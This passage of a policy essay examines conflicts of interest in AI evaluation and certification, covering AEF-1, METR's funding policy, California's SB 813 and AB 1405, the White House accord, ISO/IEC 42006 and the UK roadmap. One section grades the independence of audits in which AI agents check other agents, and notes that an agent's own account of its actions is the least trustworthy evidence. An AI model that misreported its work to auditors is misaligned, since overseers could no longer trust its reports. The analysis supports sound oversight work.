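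An accreditor could read the rules more broadly. Research grants are a financial relationship, and a certifier's management must assign responsibility for developing certification requirements. An impartiality committee could therefore ask who paid for the evidence behind a test. But the rules don't require it to ask, or to look for evidence on a rival test.

The next edition seems unlikely to change this. The German standards body DIN (2026) took comments on a final draft until 28 October 2026. iTeh's *EN ISO/IEC 17065:2012/prA1* (2025) summarises an earlier draft amendment that dealt mostly with terminology and risk management. The summary lists no change on research funding.

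No study seems to have measured whether certifiers became more accurate after adopting these rules. Two cases give some reason for doubt. Neither tests ISO's rules directly, but in both, auditors had good rules and still gave false verdicts. Gujarat's auditors had rules on competence and rotation, and could lose their licences, yet they falsely passed 29 of every 100 readings. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some trapped behind locked exits. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met SA8000, a standard for working conditions that forbids locked exits.

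### Seven rules for research that certifiers pay for

The tests suggest several rules for a fund that takes certifiers' money. In the table, "direct" means the evidence comes from scientific research, though not research on certification, and "analogy" means it comes from another activity.

| Rule | Closest evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Certifiers pay into a blind pool | Central pool in Gujarat, tested only as part of a package | Analogy |
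| Outsiders choose the studies and scientists | Random assignment in Gujarat, part of the same package | Analogy |
| Scientists register their protocols | Heart trials before and after 2000 | Direct, but cause uncertain |
| Scientists may publish whatever they find | No controlled test; the heart-rhythm researcher who lost his contracts | Direct, but only a case |
| Scientists share their data | Reanalysis of two air pollution studies | Direct, but only a case |
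| The fund pays for replication | Rechecks in Gujarat, part of the same package | Analogy |
| Funders have no vote on the standard | No controlled test; the letter about Hydrolevel's boiler part | Analogy |

In a blind pool, scientists would not know which certifier's money paid for their study, and certifiers could not direct their money to a particular study. Each certifier would commit a fixed amount for several years, so it could not punish an unwelcome result by paying less. The pool should still publish a list of its contributors. With only two or three contributors, scientists could easily guess whose money they had, so the pool would work better if insurers and large buyers also paid in.

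Random assignment is harder to copy in AI safety research because few scientists can design a good test for an AI agent, whereas any qualified auditor in Gujarat could measure a factory's wastewater. An independent committee, like those at the Health Effects Institute, could set the topic, reject weak proposals and draw lots among the good ones. Drawing lots would prevent a sponsor from favouring scientists who already liked its test.

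The registered protocol should name the rival test as well as the sponsor's. It should also define a missed hazard, so that nobody can relax the definition after seeing the results.

A right to publish is fairly easy to write into a contract. The certifier might get 30 days to point out confidential information, with no power to delay the paper further. But this right would not have been enough to protect Winkle, the heart-rhythm researcher whose contracts the drug companies cancelled. The fund should therefore guarantee the money until the study is finished.

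Sharing data openly requires some care in AI because developers could train their systems on published test questions. An independent archive could keep the questions private and let qualified critics repeat the analysis there, much as the reanalysis team worked with confidential health records.

Replication need not be very expensive. Repeating one study in five at half the original cost would add 10% to the fund's research budget. Some of the money should go to checking findings by a different method, such as comparing test results with later accidents, because repeating a study exactly would not expose a weak test.

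The rules would probably work better together, as Duflo and colleagues argue about their own package. A blind pool does little if the largest contributor can choose the scientists, and an independent committee may become cautious if that contributor can withdraw its funding the next year.

The ban on funders voting on the standard should also cover drafting it, since drafting gave James of McDonnell & Miller most of his influence over the boiler code. Funders could still give evidence and answer the committee's questions in public.

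## How the rules for AI evaluators and certifiers measure up

Most current rules for AI evaluators and certifiers cover who pays the evaluator, who owns it and who employs its staff. These rules deal with money coming in, whereas a certifier's research grant is money going out, usually to a university. The rules therefore limit the conflict of interest from client payments in several useful ways, but they barely address research funded by certifiers.

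### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum issued AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations of AI systems, on 4 December 2025. Evaluators largely wrote it for themselves. According to the *Governance* page on Transluce's website, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists AEF-1 among the standards that METR's staff contributed to.

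Under AEF-1, the developer of the system being evaluated must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it. One question on the accompanying checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

The AI Evaluator Forum added further conditions in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company with much of the access its employees have. The signatories want companies to use only evaluators that no leading AI company owns or governs, that do no other significant business with those companies, and that accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also want companies to embed several organisations and let them report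 where they disagree.

These rules sensibly limit how much a developer's money can influence a verdict. But because they address the evaluator's relationship with AI developers, an evaluator could follow all of them and still use a test whose supporting research came entirely from a company that sells the test.

### The criticism of AEF-1

People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's map of evaluators' ties to AI companies by pointing him to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published on 3 December, Bak-Coleman (2026) complains that AEF-1, at about 19 pages, does not draw on the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields.

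Bak-Coleman invents a story to show what the checklist could miss. A brother and sister found an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with funding from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He writes a favourable evaluation and takes the job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

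Bak-Coleman's most convincing objection concerns timing. The checklist question covers people who work for a developer during the evaluation, but not those who recently left or hope to join soon. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. He gives three examples. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the answer to the employment question was "No". A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating an OpenAI model. Another left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI.

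None of these examples shows that anyone softened a finding. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR seems to have published the information even though no checklist question covered it. AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts is also broader than any question on the checklist. But the checklist is the part readers can compare across reports, and a plain "No" could easily mislead them. Adding "in the past four years, or under discussion" to the question would solve most of the problem.

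An assessor funded by a competitor of the company it assesses is a harder case. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the assessment. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

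The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. The Forum partly closes the gap in AEF-1 in its September letter, where it objects to ownership or governance by any leading AI company, including a competitor. A minority investment like Anthropic's could still be acceptable under the letter.

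Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. This matters more for research than for individual verdicts, because a donor usually funds an organisation's whole programme and can influence which methods it develops. The same objection would apply to a donor who owned shares in a certifier.

### METR's policy in use

METR sets strict limits on its own income. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, whereas Transluce accepts such donations. METR says its funding comes from foundations, individuals and pooled funds, plus a small contract with the European AI Office.

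METR uses a significant amount of free access to AI developers' models for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The developers therefore help METR build its methods, although not with cash.

METR applies the reasonable-outsider test, which Bak-Coleman borrowed for his own critique, to conflicts of interest among its staff. Staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and what the person contributed to the assessment, then judge how an outsider would react to seeing all of it published. This test is much broader than a list of banned relationships, but METR's staff have to guess what the outsider would think.

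METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, tested the policy. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

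METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. That is an honest way to handle redactions, but outsiders cannot reanalyse the undisclosed evidence the way Krewski's team reanalysed the air pollution data. They have to rely more on METR's judgment, so the job talks matter more than they would if the evidence were public.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to an audit client would probably have to withdraw. Gyges also argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

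The point about revocable authority seems more serious to me. METR loses no income if it criticises Anthropic, but it could lose the access it needs for its next assessment, and a rule about donations cannot prevent that.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a non-profit, and Accenture, a consulting firm so large that it could do a lot of business with an AI company without depending on it. The Forum's letter would rule out an evaluator with significant other business, so it could exclude a firm that meets Anthropic's requirements.

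In its public account of its funding, METR says it takes no money from AI developers but does not mention certifiers. AIUC's co-founder sits on METR's board, and AIUC could benefit if METR's methods became the basis for certificates. A ban on developers' money does not cover this kind of tie, though I know of no evidence that the tie has influenced METR's research.

### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

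California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the law the first framework of its kind in the United States. The full text is on GovBuddy, a legislation-tracking site, under *SB 813* (2026).

The law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate independent verification organisations. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the approval criteria, and the procedures for suspending or removing a verifier. The first verifiers may be approved after that date.

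A verifier may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The verifier must also not depend on that company for its operations or management. The agency must consider these points when it writes its criteria, and it must include conflicts of interest among the possible grounds for removal.

The ban on result-based payment is useful but fairly easy to satisfy. A developer can pay a flat fee and still hire someone else the following year, as factories in Gujarat could under the old audit system.

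Under SB 813, an applicant to become a verifier must submit its own proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods for the agency to approve, but it does not have to disclose who paid for the evidence behind those methods. Once approved, a verifier must report each year any changes in its funding sources that bear on its independence. This requirement covers money the verifier receives, but not grants it gives to scientists.

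Under SB 813, a university can itself become a verifier. If a certifier then began to fund it, the university might have to report the money, because it would now count as income. The same grant to a university that was not a verifier would go unreported.

The agency must also set up working groups to help identify standards. Their members must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law does not require members to disclose who funds their research, although the agency could ask.

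In an earlier draft, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Attorney General would have approved the verifiers and written conflict-of-interest rules for them. Courts would also have presumed that certified developers had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Weil and Dattani both criticised this liability protection, and it is not in the final law. A court may now treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. No developer has to hire a verifier, so a certificate is worth less than under the earlier draft, and developers have less reason to seek a lenient one.

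Newsom approved a companion law, AB 1405, in the same session. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may offer or carry out the AI audits the law covers from 1 January 2029. They may not seek or negotiate a job with a company while auditing it. They also may not do an audit if they have a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the Attorney General.

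AB 1405 would therefore forbid the kind of job talks Bak-Coleman describes, at least in audits the law covers. An earlier draft also required a 12-month gap between working for a company and auditing it, in either order, but the summary of the final law does not include that gap. Licensed accountants can qualify for an exemption from some of the independence rules, which matters because accounting firms are entering this market.

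### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, several large AI companies agreed in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to monitor risks, set up internal controls, and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check whether the controls work. Desai, the head of the audit firm Schellman, objects that the accord does not specify who may do this work, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest.

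Two developers could therefore keep the same promise in very different ways. One might invite a hostile expert to examine everything, while the other might hire the firm that designed its controls and ask it to check a small part of them. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins, published methods, and independent review of assessors' quality.

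All of this would probably help, and much of it would also favour established audit firms, which already have quality reviews and accreditation. Desai also praises the joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC as a promising step. Schellman works with AIUC, a relationship the article's disclosure note does not mention.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed its first agreements, with four assessors, and presented them as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible and thinks the four are good choices. But he points out that the agreements fall short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. The criticism relies on Altman's pledge because the accord is too vague for this shortfall to breach it.

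### ISO/IEC 42006 and the British roadmap

ISO/IEC 42006 is the international standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. The impartiality requirements in ISO/IEC 17021-1 do not cover research funding.

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) classify ISO/IEC 42006's impartiality requirements as rules about who controls the auditor. The conflict at issue is mainly that the client pays the auditor. An accreditor checks whether certifiers follow the rules, so at least an outside body can withhold approval.

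UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, was running a pilot to accredit certifiers of AI management systems when the government published its AI assurance roadmap in September 2025. The government considered certifying the processes that assurance firms use, but decided that the market was not mature enough. It worried that certifying a process might suggest agreement about the right method where none existed. That worry is sensible and applies equally to a standard that rests on one company's research.

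The government chose to start with the people who do assurance work. It planned a consortium that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a list of skills, and a description of the information that assurance providers need from their clients. The roadmap sets no conflict-of-interest rule, although the consortium could put one in the code.

The roadmap does more about research, announcing an £11 million fund to develop new ways of checking highly capable AI systems because market incentives to invest in this were weak. Defenders of provider-funded research start from the same observation. The fund is large enough to matter, since it is close to the £12 million cost of the first York programme.

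But the government also wants the fund to help create a flourishing assurance market, and a new test that companies can sell fits that aim better than a study showing that an existing test isn't worth buying. So the fund may still favor tests that can be sold, even though certifiers don't decide what it pays for. The roadmap does not require the fund to compare rival methods, or to choose scientists with no stake in them.

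### Grading independence on three axes

Most of these rules treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading the independence of each audit from 0 to 3 on each of three axes. Their proposal concerns AI agents, including agents that audit other agents.

The first axis is who controls the auditor. A company that reviews itself gets 0, and a second team in the same chain of command gets 1. A separate organisation gets 2 if the company under audit pays it. The top grade, 3, requires someone other than the company to appoint and pay the auditor, and the auditor must have an enforceable right of access. A Californian verifier paid by the developer would get 2 at most. METR would also fall short of 3 for its work at Anthropic, because although METR's donors pay for the work, Anthropic chose METR and can end its access.

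The second axis is shared technology. An auditing agent built on the same model as the agent it checks may have the same blind spots. Suppose each misses a share *p* of all faults, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*. The share that both miss is:

Missed by both = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two auditors each miss 20% of problems and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 4%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%, and at a correlation of 1, both miss 20% and the second auditor adds nothing. Hiring more auditors of the same kind does not help much. If ρ is the correlation between auditors, *n* of them are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent auditors. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than 2.

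The third axis is whether anyone could have tampered with the evidence. An agent's own account of what it did gets 0, and ordinary logs under the provider's control get 1. Higher grades require records that would reveal later changes or that the system could not have fabricated.

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, so even an auditor with excellent independence gets a 1 if they rely on the company's own logs. In a mathematical study of a purchasing agent, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit, with a human team, a second AI agent and the provider's logs, would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This figure is only illustrative because it depends on assumed values, including that 90% of the second agent's misses have the same cause as the first agent's.

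The proposal handles the conflict of interest that arises when clients pay their certifiers better than a simple yes or no would, but it does not grade the test itself. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that "a high grade on a badly designed audit buys only well-attested irrelevance". By their own arithmetic, if ten certifiers use the same test, their ten certificates are worth one opinion on any hazard the test leaves out, because their misses have a correlation of 1.

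A fourth axis could address this by giving a test 0 if only its seller had paid for research on it, and 3 if scientists with no stake in it had compared it with a serious rival. Ghanem and Al-Bander already want important records to include a note of what the auditor observed and what was left out, with reasons. A standards committee could ask for a similar note about the research behind a test.

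### The rules compared

| Rule | Who pays for the verdict | Who pays for the research | Who writes the standard | Disclosure | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Developer may not control the evaluator financially | Outside its subject, which is single evaluations | Evaluators | Conflicts, including competitors' stakes | Evaluators complete a checklist |
| METR's policy | Donors, never AI companies | Donors, with free model access from developers | METR develops its own methods | Unresolved conflicts, in each report | METR itself |
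| SB 813 | Developer, but not according to the result | No rule | Verifier proposes methods, state sets criteria | Yearly report on changes in the verifier's funding | State can remove a verifier |
| AB 1405 | Auditor may not have an interest that impairs independence | No specific rule | Not its subject | Public register of auditors | Removal or referral to the Attorney General |
| White House accord | Left to the developer | No rule | Left open | No rule on conflicts | Companies' own promises |
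| ISO/IEC 42006 | Usually the client | No rule in the general rulebook it builds on | International committees | Certifier documents risks to impartiality | Accreditor |
| UK roadmap | Usually the client | £11 million public fund | Standards bodies; a consortium drafts the code of ethics | Left to the code | None yet |
| Three-axis proposal | Top grade only if someone other than the client pays | Not graded | Not graded | Grades for each audit | None yet |

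### One grant under these rules

Suppose a certifier gives a university $2 million to study the certifier's test for AI agents. The scientists publish honest results, and a standards committee adopts the test, though nobody has studied a rival test. The certifier now sells the test to developers and applies to become a verifier in California.

Under AEF-1, the certifier could complete the checklist without mentioning the grant, because no developer controls the certifier or employs any of its staff. The White House accord would not stop it either, and the grant would not change the certifier's grade on the three-axis scale.

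In its application under SB 813, the certifier would have to describe the test but not say who paid for the research. Its yearly reports would cover its income, so the $2 million it spent would not appear in them. AB 1405 refers to financial interests in general. The more natural reading is that it concerns the auditor's ties to the company under audit, though an official might argue that a certifier with $2 million invested in a test cannot be objective about it.

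An accreditor applying the ISO rules could ask about the grant but would not have to. METR's conflict-of-interest standard is broad enough to cover the grant if METR received it, since a reasonable outsider might well trust METR's view of the test less. The British fund could pay for a study of a rival if someone applied to do one.

A developer could offer a certifier a $100,000 bonus for a favourable verdict. SB 813 forbids a verifier to accept such terms, the Forum's letter rejects them, and an auditor who accepted them would probably break AB 1405.

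California could close much of this gap before 2028 without a new law. The agency is still writing its application requirements, and applicants already have to list their methods. It could also ask them who paid for the evidence behind each method and who, if anyone, has compared that method with an alternative. This certifier would have to say that it paid for the evidence itself and that nobody has made the comparison. The agency could then ask for a comparison before approving the test.
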